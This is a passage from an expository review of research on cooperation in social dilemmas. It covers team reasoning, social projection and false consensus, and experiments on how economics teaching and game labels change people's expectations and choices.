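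In Bacharach's theory, pessimism can have this effect when the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and −2 and members underestimate ω. Suppose that 80 percent of people identify with the group, but these members all believe that only 40 percent do. They will all defect, and so never find out that they were wrong. Pessimism cannot have this effect when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, because members then cooperate however low they think ω is.

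### Wavering between "I" and "we"

Bacharach never finished explaining where ω comes from, but he noticed that a player might first see the prisoner's dilemma as a chance for both to gain, and then worry that his partner could double-cross him. Smerilli (2014), in *New Perspectives on Cooperation and Team Reasoning*, builds a model on this idea. To fear a double-cross, a player has to imagine a partner who expects him to cooperate and defects anyway. So the player must be able to see the game both as "we" and as "I", at least alternately.

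In Smerilli's model, a player reaches an answer by thinking as "we" or as "I", then looks at it from the other point of view. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who thinks as "we" settles on mutual cooperation but then notices what he or his partner could gain by defecting. If he thinks as "I", he settles on mutual defection but then notices how much better the pair could do. He can go back and forth like this indefinitely. In Hi-Lo, he stops once he has reached High by thinking as "we", because he has no reason to abandon it when he thinks as "I".

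The larger the gain he notices, the more likely he is to switch. If he switches from "we" to "I" with probability a and from "I" to "we" with probability b, then in the long run he thinks as "we" b / (a + b) of the time. In Smerilli's worked example, each player could gain 5 points by deserting the outcome that is best for the group, while the group's average could rise by 9 points from the selfish outcome. She adds the two players' temptations to get 10, so the chance of thinking as "we" is 9/19 and the chance of thinking as "I" is 10/19.

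In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player could gain 2 by defecting from mutual cooperation, and moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would raise the average payoff by 2. The chance of thinking as "we" is then 2/(2 + 2 + 2), or one-third. The game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and −2 also gives one-third. With that chance, by Bacharach's calculation, a third of players would cooperate in the first game and nobody would in the second. Smerilli gives an even split for a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, but that would follow only if she counted one player's temptation to defect instead of both players'.

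The exact numbers don't matter much, since Smerilli chose these formulas only as an illustration. A more serious problem is that the formulas leave out what a player loses when his partner double-crosses him. If S fell from 0 to −100, he would presumably be far more afraid of a double-cross, but under the formulas he would still think as "we" a third of the time.

### Is team reasoning only a change of payoffs?

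The economist Ken Binmore argues that anyone who really faces a prisoner's dilemma must defect, because the payoffs already include everything that person cares about. If people cooperate, they must want something besides money. On this view, team reasoning is a roundabout way of describing people who care about their partners.

For some payoffs, caring about the other player's points is enough to make cooperation rational. Suppose a player values both players' points equally, and the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If his partner cooperates, the average is 3 when he cooperates and 2.5 when he defects. If his partner defects, the average is 2.5 when he cooperates and 1 when he defects. He should therefore cooperate whatever his partner does. Gold and Colman say that equal weights turn this game into Hi-Lo, but with these payoffs, equal weights make cooperation the dominant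 choice. An observer who saw this player cooperate couldn't tell whether he was a team reasoner or an ordinary altruist.

Altruism and team reasoning can lead to different choices when the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and −2. For two players who value each other's points as much as their own, mutual cooperation is worth 2, mutual defection is worth 1, and one player cooperating while the other defects is worth 1/2. Each should cooperate only if he thinks the other is more than 25% likely to cooperate, so two perfect altruists can both end up defecting. Two team reasoners who know how the other thinks will cooperate, because they compare pairs of choices rather than just their own two options. Gold makes a similar point about dislike of inequality and about Rabin's model, which usually leave mutual defection as an equilibrium.

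So team reasoning can do something that changing the payoffs cannot, but it still depends on what players believe about each other. In Bacharach's theory, these beliefs are about how often people think as "we", which is at least a psychological fact. In Sugden's, they are partly about what other people believe, which brings back something like the circular reasoning in Hi-Lo. Gold and Colman report that in Sugden's later work even a convention of choosing Low can count as team reasoning in Hi-Lo, because it leaves both players better off than either could guarantee alone.

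### Can reason require people to think as "we"?

If team reasoners do better, refusing to be one may seem irrational. The philosopher Susan Hurley held that a theory of rational choice should address whether a person ought to act as an individual or as part of a group. Another philosopher, David Gauthier, thinks that rational players must aim for an outcome in which no player could do better without another doing worse, though he recognises that he has no argument for this.

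Gold and Colman doubt that anyone will find one. In game theory, being rational means choosing effective means to a goal. Someone who asks whether he would do better to think as "I" or as "we" needs a goal to judge by, and if he uses his own goal or the group's, he has already assumed an answer.

Gold and Colman conclude that putting the individual's goals before the group's needs some justification other than the fact that individuals make the choices. Strictly speaking, a person makes each choice at a particular moment, and what he wants then may be bad for him in the long run. Most people don't think his momentary wishes should win just because he chooses at that moment.

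Neither Bacharach nor Sugden thinks that reason requires anyone to identify with a group. A moral theory could require it, but someone who accepted that theory could still doubt that others reason as members of the group. Smerilli quotes the utilitarian Donald Regan's rule to cooperate "with whoever else is cooperating", but anyone who follows it still has to find out who the other cooperators are.

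### What the experiments show

Colman and colleagues tested whether people choose what is best for a pair when they could earn more by doing something else. Their 81 participants, mostly undergraduates in Leicester, each played nine games with an anonymous partner. In four of the games, which were presented as stories, players chose among five ways of assigning money to themselves and their partners. Players earned what they assigned to themselves plus what their partners assigned to them.

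| Story | Best for the pair (self, other) | Share who chose it | Best for oneself (self, other) | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting for charity with a best friend | £5, £6 | 59% | £6, £4 | 35% |
| Collecting for a campaign against a genetically modified crop site | £4, £6 | 49% | £6, £3 | 36% |
| Entering a prize draw with a neighbour | £5, £6 | 23% | £6, £2 | 54% |
| Playing online poker with a classmate | £4, £5 | 22% | £5, £2 | 59% |

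Altruism could explain many of these choices. In the charity story, choosing what was best for the pair cost a player £1 and gave his partner £2 more, whatever the partner did. Anyone who valued his partner's money more than half as much as his own would have chosen it. But a fixed level of altruism cannot explain why the results differed so much between stories. In the prize draw, giving up £1 brought the partner £4, yet fewer than half as many people did it as in the charity story. The stories may have changed whether people thought as "we", or they may have made people more generous towards a friend collecting for charity than towards a neighbour in a prize draw.

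The other five games had no story. In each, one pair of choices was the only Nash equilibrium, and another pair paid both players £1 or £2 more. Between 53 and 57 percent of players chose the option that was best for the pair in four of the games, and 86 percent did in the fifth. Most of them expected their partner to choose it too, in which case they could have earned £1 more by choosing differently. So they weren't purely selfish, at least if they understood the game. But giving up that £1 gave their partner £2 or £3 more, so an altruist might have done the same. In the fifth game, someone who valued both players' money equally would have chosen this option whatever they expected their partner to do.

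Depending on the game, between 12 and 24 percent of those who chose the option that was best for the pair did not expect their partner to do so. Sugden's theory does not explain their choice, while Bacharach's theory and altruism both can.

In *Testing team reasoning*, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) avoided the problem of altruism by using games in which both players always earn the same. Each player saw cards worth various numbers of points. If both picked the same card, each earned its points. Otherwise, they earned nothing. The computer shuffled the cards separately for each player, so players could not tell apart two cards with the same number.

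Suppose two players each pick one of four options, three worth 10 points and one worth 9, and score only if they pick the same one. If both pick a 10 at random, they match only a third of the time and earn 3.3 points each on average, while two players who pick the 9 always earn 9. A team reasoner therefore picks the 9, and someone who expects his partner to choose at random picks a 10. But picking the 9 doesn't prove that a player is team reasoning, since he might pick it just because it stands out.

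In the first experiment, 632 students played online. The researchers tried to make half of them think as "we" by pairing people of the same nationality and political preference, having them count words such as "our" in a passage, and giving each pair a shared lottery. But these students felt hardly any closer to their partners than the other half did, and they made no more team-reasoning choices, averaging 4.8 in ten questions against 4.9. Across both halves, students who felt closer to their partners made more of these choices, but the correlation was only 0.18.

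In the second experiment, 220 people each came to a laboratory with a friend and played 20 games with either that friend or a stranger. Those who played with friends felt much closer to their partners, but they made about as many team-reasoning choices on average as those who played with strangers. Closeness correlated with team reasoning among strangers (0.25) but not noticeably among friends (0.07). When Thom and colleagues grouped players by their whole pattern of choices, 46 percent of those with strangers looked like team reasoners, compared with 21 percent of those with friends.

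The friends' choices were related instead to how they thought their partners were approaching the game. Thom and colleagues suggest that friends tried to predict each other's choices and match them. If so, they weren't very good at it. Friends picked the same card 4.6 times on average, compared with 5.2 for strangers.

All these findings about closeness are correlations. Nobody in the card games could gain by letting a partner down, so the games don't show whether people who think as "we" would resist a temptation to defect. Players readily assumed that their partners thought as they did. In the second experiment, 89 percent of those who said they always went for the highest number believed their partner was doing the same.

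## Judging other people by oneself

Psychologists use the term "social projection" for predicting what others will do from what one would do oneself. Card players who assumed that their partners thought as they did were at least using the information they had, since a player who has never met his partner still knows how he would play.

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, cite a 1931 study in which students who admitted to more cheating in exams also expected more of it from other students. If people do the same in social dilemmas, someone inclined to defect will expect defection even if nobody has ever defected against him. The psychologists Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski thought instead that he had learned his pessimism from experience that his own behaviour had distorted.

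### The triangle hypothesis

Kelley and Stahelski (1970), in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, inferred from earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments that cooperators believe some people are cooperative and others competitive, while competitors believe everyone is competitive. Psychologists call this the triangle hypothesis because, on a chart, the range of people that someone expects to meet is a single point for the most competitive and widens steadily towards the most cooperative.

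Suppose a competitor who always defects plays ten rounds with each of ten partners. Three of the partners also always defect. The other seven cooperate in the first round and then copy whatever he did in the round before. Each of the seven therefore cooperates once and defects nine times, so he sees 7 cooperative moves out of 100. A player who used the same strategy as those seven would see 70 with the same partners.

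Both players have an accurate record of the same ten people. The competitor mistakenly thinks his partners defect because of their nature, when most of them are responding to him. He could correct this mistake by considering the first round, in which seven of the ten cooperated. The hypothesis therefore assumes that competitors overlook this kind of evidence or explain it away.

Schlenker and Goldman (1978), in *Cooperators and Competitors in Conflict*, found signs that noncooperators judge others by themselves. They paired 158 cooperators and noncooperators with opponents of either kind. The noncooperators mostly expected competition and misidentified cooperative opponents, while the cooperators judged their opponents by how they behaved. However, players in mixed pairs became more like each other, so Schlenker and Goldman suggested minor changes to the hypothesis.

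Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981), in *Role enactment versus typology*, got a contrary result with 784 undergraduates. They had competitors play the role of a cooperator to see whether their view of other people would change. They concluded that this view depends on the role a person has chosen for the moment, not on personality type. This is evidence against the idea that competitors cannot change their beliefs, but it is weaker evidence against the mechanism that Kelley and Stahelski proposed, since a competitor who starts to cooperate will also get more cooperation back.

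A weakness of these early tests is that they classified people by asking whether they wanted to play cooperatively or competitively, which is close to asking what they would do in the game. Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues therefore left such studies out of the main part of their 2018 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results), *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. Adding them raised the average difference in expectations between cooperative people and others from 0.41 to 0.64 standard deviations.

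In a 1992 study, the psychologist Paul Van Lange avoided the problem by classifying 123 Dutch participants according to how they divided points with another person. Pletzer and colleagues calculate that the cooperative participants expected 0.74 standard deviations more cooperation than the rest. Competitors, who want to come out ahead of others, expected about as much cooperation as individualists, who only want to do well themselves. This fits the triangle hypothesis, because both groups tend to defect and so provoke defection. But it also fits the simpler idea that defectors expect others to defect because they would defect themselves.

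### Expecting others to be like oneself

In 1977 the psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Krueger and Clement recount that the students who agreed gave higher estimates of how many students would agree than those who refused did. Ross and his colleagues called this the false consensus effect.

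In social dilemmas, false consensus and the triangle hypothesis both predict that competitors will expect others to compete. The triangle hypothesis predicts that cooperators will expect others to vary, while false consensus predicts that they will expect mostly other cooperators. A later variant, the cone model, holds that everyone projects their own tendencies onto others, but that individualists do so most strongly.

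| Person | Triangle hypothesis | False consensus | Cone model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Expects a mixture | Expects cooperators | Leans towards expecting cooperators, but allows for variety |
| Individualist | Expects competition | Expects individualists | Expects nearly everyone to be an individualist |
| Competitor | Expects competition | Expects competitors | Leans towards expecting competitors, but allows for variety |

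To tell these accounts apart, researchers need to know how much people expect others to vary, as well as what they expect on average. Aksoy and Weesie (2012), in *Beliefs about the social orientations of others*, estimated both. People who cared more about others' outcomes expected others to care more too, as all three accounts predict. But individualists expected less variation than cooperators or competitors, which supports the cone model. Under the triangle hypothesis, competitors should have expected the least.

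Pletzer and colleagues suggest a reason why individualists might be so confident in their expectations of others. People commonly think of others as selfish, but not as wanting to beat everyone else, so this stereotype matches how individualists see themselves but not how competitors see themselves.

Experience could also produce some false consensus without any projection. FORRT's textbook chapter *False Consensus Effect* notes that people tend to associate with others of similar backgrounds and values. A cooperator who lives among cooperators may describe his acquaintances accurately and be wrong only in assuming that strangers are like them.

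### A sample of one

Ross and his colleagues considered the effect irrational. If cooperators and defectors estimate the same percentage differently, at least one group must be wrong. The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that people can be wrong without having reasoned badly. A person's own choice is evidence about the population, even though it is a sample of one.

Suppose a player wonders what share of people would cooperate with someone who had already cooperated with them. He thinks 20, 50 and 80 percent are equally likely. A person picked at random is four times as likely to be willing to cooperate if the share is 80 percent as if it is 20 percent. So if the player asks himself what he would do and finds that he is willing, he should now consider 80 percent four times as likely as 20 percent.

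| Share who would cooperate | Probability before he considers himself | Probability if he would cooperate | Probability if he would defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1/3 | 2/15 | 8/15 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 5/15 | 5/15 |
| 80% | 1/3 | 8/15 | 2/15 |
| Chance that a stranger would cooperate | 50% | 62% | 38% |

He gets the 62 percent by multiplying each share by its new probability and adding the results. The willing player and the unwilling one began with the same beliefs and reasoned correctly, yet their forecasts are now 24 points apart. If they had considered every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, the forecasts would be two-thirds and one-third. The general formula for that case is (k + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of people observed, including oneself, and k is the number of them who would cooperate.

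So a defector can be too pessimistic without being unreasonable. But the formula also implies that he should give his own choice less weight as he learns about other people. Krueger and Clement tested this by asking 222 students to imagine the sandwich-board experiment and estimate how many people had agreed to take part. Before they had any information, students who would have worn the board gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would not, a difference well within what the formula allows.

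Krueger and Clement then asked them to imagine meeting one participant who had agreed, then 3, then 20. After 20, both groups' estimates should have been over 90 percent and less than 5 points apart. Instead they averaged 67 and 52 percent. Even if they doubted that the 20 were a fair sample, that would not explain why their own choice still affected their estimates so much.

In another of their experiments, 122 students estimated how many people would agree with each of 40 statements about themselves. Some were warned about false consensus, some saw the correct figure after each estimate, and some got both. Neither the warning nor the feedback noticeably reduced the bias, even in combination. People seem to treat their own response as special evidence, so a pessimist may keep judging others by himself even when he has better information.

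### Does projection explain who cooperates?

A person who expects others to be like himself might still ignore that expectation when he chooses. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2009), in *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, tested whether this expectation affects behaviour. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees his choice before responding. If the first mover defects, the game ends and each gets 10 points.

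| Outcome | First mover gets | Second mover gets |
|---|---|---|
| First mover defects | 10 | 10 |
| Both cooperate | 14 | 14 |
| First mover cooperates, second mover defects | 7 | 17 |

The second mover doesn't need to predict anything, so his choice shows only whether he would rather return cooperation or exploit it. The first mover has to predict whether the second will return cooperation. If he puts the probability at p, cooperating earns him 14p + 7(1 − p) on average, which is at least 10 when p is 3/7 or more. Even a selfish first mover should therefore cooperate if he is at least 43 percent confident that the second will too. In the three-share example, someone who would return cooperation is 62 percent confident and should cooperate first, while someone who would exploit it is 38 percent confident and should not.

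All 160 participants, students in London, chose what they would do as second mover and then as first mover, before the computer assigned the roles. In earlier experiments, people who exploited cooperation as second movers had also tended to defect as first movers, and Blanco and colleagues wanted to know why. Some theories of fairness predict the opposite. Someone who hates unequal outcomes would reciprocate cooperation, but should be especially wary of cooperating first, because he might end up with 7 points to the other player's 17.

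One possible explanation is that people expect second movers to behave as they themselves would, and then choose the best reply to that expectation. Another is that a general liking for cooperation directly affects both choices, whatever people expect. To separate the two, Blanco and colleagues varied what participants did or learned before they chose as first movers.

| Before choosing as first mover | Participants | Cooperated as first mover | Made the same choice in both roles | Chose the selfish best reply |
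|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guess or information about second movers | 40 | 27.5% | 67.5% | Not measured |
| They guessed how many of the nine others in their session would return cooperation | 60 | 55% | 82% | 83% of the time, given their guess |
| They learned the true number | 60 | 57% | 65% | 63% of the time, given the true number |

If the two choices were unrelated, about half the participants in each group would have made the same choice in both roles. The choices matched most often among those who had just guessed what others would do. Their guesses correlated strongly (0.81) with their own second-mover choices. Since they made these choices before guessing, some people may have shaped their guesses to justify them. Only seven of the 60 guessed the right number.

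Participants also acted on their guesses. First movers who cooperated had guessed on average that 6.2 of the nine others would return cooperation, compared with 2.7 for those who defected. All 17 people who guessed three or fewer defected, and all 13 who guessed seven or more cooperated. Ten people defected although their guess made cooperation the better choice for a selfish player. But six of them had guessed exactly four, which meant cooperating would have earned only 0.11 points more on average, so a slight dislike of risk is enough to explain why those six defected.

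Telling people the true number removes projection as an explanation, because they no longer have to guess. But among people who were told, those who would return cooperation were still somewhat more likely to cooperate first. Blanco and colleagues put the difference at 3 to 7 percentage points, but the coefficients they report imply about 11 to 26. The estimate is imprecise and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Seven people in this group cooperated when a selfish player would have defected, and five of them had also cooperated as second movers.

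Projection followed by a best reply therefore seems to explain much of the match between the two choices, and a direct link a smaller and less certain part. Among those who guessed, once the researchers knew a person's guess, also knowing his second move barely helped them predict his first. But Blanco and colleagues warn against a more exact division. People who strongly prefer to cooperate may also make the most hopeful guesses, in which case some of the effect of preferences would look like an effect of beliefs.

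In the group that made no guess about second movers, 55 percent would have returned cooperation, so cooperating first would have earned 10.85 points on average, against 10 for defecting. Yet only 27.5 percent cooperated first. In the group that had to guess, about the same share would have returned cooperation, but twice as many cooperated first. Perhaps some people defect first because they haven't thought about what others would do, and thinking about it makes them more hopeful.

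To use himself as a guide, a first mover has to imagine being the second mover and then assume that the other player would make the same choice. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic Trust*, expect this double projection to produce only a small correlation, but still to be more accurate than tossing a coin. The correlation in London was much higher, probably because participants had just made the second mover's choice themselves.

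### Personality and expectations

Social value orientation is a more general measure of someone's preferences than a single move in a game. In one common test, people choose repeatedly among options such as 500 points each, 560 for oneself and 300 for another person, or 490 for oneself and 90 for the other. Someone who usually picks the equal split counts as prosocial. An individualist picks the option with 560 for himself, and a competitor picks the one with 490 because it puts him furthest ahead of the other person. Psychologists often group individualists and competitors as "proselfs".

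Pletzer and colleagues combined 33 studies with 4,793 participants and found that prosocials expected 0.41 standard deviations more cooperation than proselfs did. If expectations follow a bell curve, a random prosocial would expect more cooperation than a random proself about 61 percent of the time. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished reduced the difference to 0.30. Individualists and competitors did not differ noticeably.

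The correlation between orientation and expectations was 0.21, far below the 0.81 between people's guesses and their own moves in London. Cooperation had a correlation of 0.32 with orientation and 0.63 with expectations. Pletzer and colleagues estimate that 0.12 of the 0.32 runs through expectations and the other 0.20 is direct. By this estimate, prosocials cooperate more partly because they expect more cooperation, but mostly for other reasons. The estimate assumes that expectations come before choices, and Pletzer and colleagues acknowledge that a different order would fit the data equally well.

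According to Pruitt and Kimmel's goal-expectation theory, what people expect of others should affect their choices only if they already want to cooperate. Yet the correlation between expectations and cooperation was 0.58 among proselfs, not significantly lower than the 0.68 among prosocials. The prospect of future rounds does not explain the correlation among proselfs, which was higher in single-round games (0.65) than in repeated ones (0.44). Purely selfish people would ignore their expectations in a single round with simultaneous choices, so either many people classified as proself are really conditional cooperators, or their stated expectations partly result from their choices.

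People might also be pessimistic because they think badly of strangers in general. In *Do Perceiver Effects in Interpersonal Perception Predict Cooperation in Social Dilemmas?*, Rau, Thielmann and colleagues had 83 students rate each other on first meeting, on a scale from cold-hearted to loving. More than a year later, those who had given kinder ratings contributed more in a public goods game, after allowing for other differences between them. But a second study with 413 people did not confirm this, so there is little evidence that a general view of strangers predicts cooperation.

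None of this explains why someone who cooperates might expect others to be selfish. *Self-other differences in social mindfulness* (Simão and Mata, 2023) suggests that people project their impulses onto others, as well as their actions. In the study, 121 students chose between objects such as two green apples and a red one, knowing that another person would choose next. Taking the red apple leaves that person with no real choice. Students who left the unique object reported more inner conflict than those who took it, and those who had resisted a selfish impulse tended to think that others would give in to theirs.

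An apple is a small sacrifice, and the finding is only a correlation. But if the same thing happens in social dilemmas, a conditional cooperator who feels tempted to defect could take his own temptation as evidence that others will defect. The level of cooperation he expects might then fall below his threshold, leading him to defect, although he would have resisted the temptation if he had expected others to resist it too.

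### Can projection lead to cooperation?

The psychologist Joachim Krueger argues that projection can also make self-interested people cooperate. In *Social projection and person perception in experimental games*, he distinguishes this idea from altruism and team reasoning. The player he describes wants only to do well for himself, but his prediction of what his partner will do changes with his own choice.

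Suppose the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a player thinks his partner will match his choice with probability r, whichever choice he makes. He expects 3r points from cooperating and 1 × r + 5 × (1 − r), or 5 − 4r, from defecting, so cooperating looks better when r is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. The two-thirds estimate from a sample of one is slightly too low, since he would expect 2 points from cooperating and 2.33 from defecting.

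For other payoffs, the required probability is (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)). In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, cooperation rose with the reward for mutual cooperation, and the required probability fell from 86 percent at the lowest reward to 60 percent at the highest. *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation* treats this kind of sensitivity to payoffs as evidence for the theory, though other theories predict it too.

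The main objection is that a player's choice does not cause his partner's. People who skip the doctor are healthier on average than people who go, but skipping appointments does not make them healthier. Likewise, a player's decision to cooperate may be a sign that his partner will cooperate too, but changing his decision would not change his partner's, so he would still do better by defecting.

Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016), in *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, reply that a player can reason this way without believing that his choice magically influences others. He only has to recognise that most people choose what the majority chooses, so his own choice is probably the common one. This answers the charge of superstition, but it doesn't show that a selfish player should cooperate. Once he notices that he is leaning towards cooperation, he already has evidence that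 others are too, and he could still earn more by defecting. The theory is more convincing as an account of how people reason than as an account of how they should reason.

Some evidence suggests that people do think like this. Toma and Woltin (2012), in *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis*, cite studies in which people who projected more strongly were more likely to cooperate. But their own research suggests that expecting to cooperate can also make people project more. People projected their traits onto a partner more when they expected to work together than when they expected to compete, and stopped when they thought the joint task would probably fail. They also doubt that cooperation based on projection would last, since people who keep meeting may find out how different they are.

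Krueger and colleagues looked for projection in a game where it should be unhelpful. In their volunteer's dilemma, a player who volunteers gets one imaginary electric shock. A player who doesn't volunteer gets none if the other player volunteers and two if neither does, so his best reply is to do the opposite of what he expects the other player to do. Yet people who volunteered were more likely than those who didn't to expect the other player to volunteer. When the researchers told people what to expect, they became more likely to do the opposite, though by less than the payoffs would justify.

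## How teaching, labels and norms change what people expect

A player who predicts a stranger's behavior from his own is relying on one example, but he has also heard a lot about how people in general behave. If he keeps hearing that everyone is selfish, he may come to expect selfishness from his next partner. He may also decide that selfishness is normal and feel freer to act that way himself. Either the expectation or the sense that selfishness is normal can lead him to defect.

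The player described earlier feels guilt worth 3 points when he exploits a cooperator, and his threshold belief is 1/2. He cooperates if he is 60 percent confident that his partner will cooperate. If he then hears that people are selfish and his confidence drops to 40 percent, he defects. He would also defect if his confidence stayed at 60 percent and his guilt fell to 1 point, which is less than the temptation to defect.

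An experimenter can tell these two changes apart by showing him that his partner has already cooperated. If only his expectation has changed, he will cooperate, but if his guilt has fallen to 1 point, he will still defect. This test could miss a smaller fall in guilt, because he would still cooperate after seeing his partner do so. When he couldn't see his partner's choice, though, he would need to be more confident than before that his partner would cooperate.

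### The norm of self-interest

In *The norm of self-interest*, the psychologist Dale Miller (2001) proposes that Western cultures have a norm that self-interest "both is and ought to be" a powerful influence on behaviour. He suggests that this norm leads people to act and speak as though they cared more about their material interests than they do.

Ylikoski's *Understanding the norm of self-interest* (2022) describes the "is" half of the norm as a folk theory that money strongly motivates people and that their opinions follow their material interests. People apply this theory mostly to others. For example, they think that paying blood donors would attract many more volunteers but would hardly affect their own decision. This seems to conflict with social projection, in which people treat their own motives as evidence about others' motives, but both can be true if cooperators expect more cooperation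 than defectors do, yet less than they themselves would offer.

Someone who believes the folk theory that people are selfish may hold back from cooperating, and so give others a reason to believe it too. Ylikoski describes a second loop, in which people who suspect each other of selfishness design institutions to stop cheats and neglect arrangements that would help people act on better motives. Living under such rules then makes selfishness look natural.

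The "ought" half concerns the reasons people give for what they do. Listeners tend to believe a selfish reason because people have little cause to invent one, whereas an unselfish reason might hide a selfish one. So people pass off their generosity as fun or as good for their reputation, and may not act on it if they can't find a selfish excuse. Ylikoski's example is that charities raise more by offering donors something like a candle in exchange than by just asking. According to Holmes, Miller and Lerner, this works because the candle lets donors present a gift as a purchase. Some donors may just like candles, though Ylikoski says they wouldn't buy them in a shop. The example bears only on the "ought" half, because donors don't need to predict whether anyone else will give.

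Ylikoski objects more broadly that economists tend to treat self-interest as the natural state and use norms only to explain departures from it. If Miller is right, a norm can also produce selfish behaviour. Ylikoski thinks only evidence can show how often this happens.

Buchter (2020), in *Promoting Social Norms via Microeconomics Teaching*, argues that university economics textbooks spread a norm of self-interest, even if their writers mean only to describe or predict behaviour. Some standard models allow for people who care about others, but the textbooks she analysed don't mention this. They present self-interested behaviour as both plausible and desirable, so students could learn to approve of selfishness as well as expect it.

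### Economics students

In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan had students play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0. The students met in groups of three, got to know each other, then went to separate rooms and chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two. The experimenters added a random amount to each student's payment so that nobody could work out what a partner had done. In some groups, students could promise to cooperate, but nobody could enforce the promises.

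| Share of choices that were defections | Economics majors | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| Groups that could make promises | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| Groups that could not | 71.8% | 47.3% |

Men defected more often than women, and economics students are more likely to be men. After controlling for sex, year of study and the version of the game, Frank and colleagues estimated that economics majors were still 17 percentage points more likely to defect than other students.

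The experiment did not measure expectations, so the gap could be due to economics majors expecting more defection. To check, the researchers gave a questionnaire to 31 students in an advanced economics course and 41 students from other subjects. Of the economics students, 58 percent said they would defect if they knew their partner would cooperate, compared with 34 percent of the others. Since the question fixed what the partner would do, different expectations can't explain this difference.

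Expectations could still explain part of the gap in the game itself. If they knew their partner would defect, 30 of the 31 economics students and 36 of the 41 others said they would defect too. At least 12 of the economics students and 22 of the others would therefore have switched from cooperating to defecting if they had expected defection. These were hypothetical answers from small groups, but they are consistent with both explanations.

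A more basic objection is that selfish students may choose economics. In groups that could not make promises, economics majors defected 73.7 percent of the time in their first two years and 70.0 percent in their last two, while other students defected 53.7 and 40.2 percent of the time. Frank and colleagues take the smaller fall among economics majors as a sign that their training had some effect. But two-thirds of the later gap already existed in the first two years, which suggests that much of the difference came from who chose the subject, unless very little teaching is enough to increase defection. The study also compared different students at each stage rather than following the same ones over time.

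Frank and colleagues surveyed students in two introductory economics courses and an astronomy course at the start of a term and again at the end. Students estimated how likely a stranger was to return a lost envelope containing $100, and how likely they were to return one themselves. They answered similar questions about a business owner whose supplier had forgotten to bill him for a computer. Answers were most likely to become more cynical in the economics course whose teacher stressed the prisoner's dilemma, less likely in the other economics course, and least likely in astronomy. The courses may have differed in many other ways, and opinions about lost envelopes may not match what students would expect a partner to do in a game.

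Studies of students' behavior have had mixed results. *The Rapid Evolution of Homo Economicus* (Ifcher and Zarghamee, 2016) cites Frey and Meier's finding that economics students gave less to charity from the start and that their studies did not change this. Bauman and Rose also found that economics majors gave less from the start and that three years of study had no effect, but non-majors who took economics courses became less generous. Yezer and colleagues left envelopes containing money in classrooms and found that students in economics classes were more likely than others to post them to the addressee. We can't infer students' expectations of each other from donations or returned envelopes, so these studies are evidence about the effects of economics teaching but not about whether expectations produce them.

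### Lessons assigned at random

Ifcher and Zarghamee avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning 276 students at Santa Clara University to short lessons. In one lesson, students read that economists assume people are self-interested and maximise their own payments, and saw how to apply this to a prisoner's dilemma and an ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of $20, and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A control group read about how economists design such games. All the students played several games before and after the lesson, including a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of $20 to give away.

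| Average change after the lesson | Self-interest lesson | Control lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Defection in the prisoner's dilemma | +23 points | +11 points |
| Gift in the dictator game | −$1.78 | −$0.35 |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | −$4.06 | −$0.61 |
| Lowest offer accepted in the ultimatum game | −$2.02 | −$0.75 |

The difference in the prisoner's dilemma was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but it was significant among students who had understood the game. The lesson made no clear difference in a public goods game.

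Ifcher and Zarghamee did not ask students what they expected others to do, but the results give some indication. The lesson made students more selfish when dividing money in a dictator game and when deciding which offers to accept, although neither role requires predicting anyone's response. It had no clear effect on contributions to the public good, where a more pessimistic view of the others should have mattered. The students seem to have learned more about how to play than about what to expect from others. That may be because some of them took the lesson as an instruction, since its title described it as an explanation of how to play such games. Ifcher and Zarghamee reply that students may also take what a teacher says in a classroom as an instruction.

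After reading that a rational responder accepts any offer, some proposers in the ultimatum game may have made their offers wrongly expecting responders to care only about money. Responders accepted 66 percent of offers after the self-interest lesson, compared with 85 percent after the control lesson. Proposers earned about the same on average as those in the control group ($9.46 and $9.73), while responders earned half as much.

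A third lesson described how people had actually behaved in earlier experiments, and had almost no effect.

### The name of the game

Changing a game's name is a much smaller intervention than teaching a lesson, but it can also affect how much people cooperate. The psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had 48 male college students play a seven-round prisoner's dilemma, calling it the "Wall Street Game" for some and the "Community Game" for others. The cooperation rate was about 35 percentage points higher in the Community Game. They found a similar effect among 40 Israeli trainee pilots, using Hebrew names for the game.

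Mollerstrom (2013) recounts in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* that the pilots in Liberman and colleagues' study predicted more first-round cooperation when the game had the community name. Their flying instructors, who made predictions but did not play, expected no difference. The pilots' predictions suggest that the label changed their expectations, but pilots who had decided to cooperate may have assumed that others would too. Pilots who expected cooperation were relatively likely to cooperate, but only when the game had the community name. In a single-round game, this would suggest that the label changed their willingness to return cooperation, but with seven rounds to play, they may instead have been thinking about later rounds.

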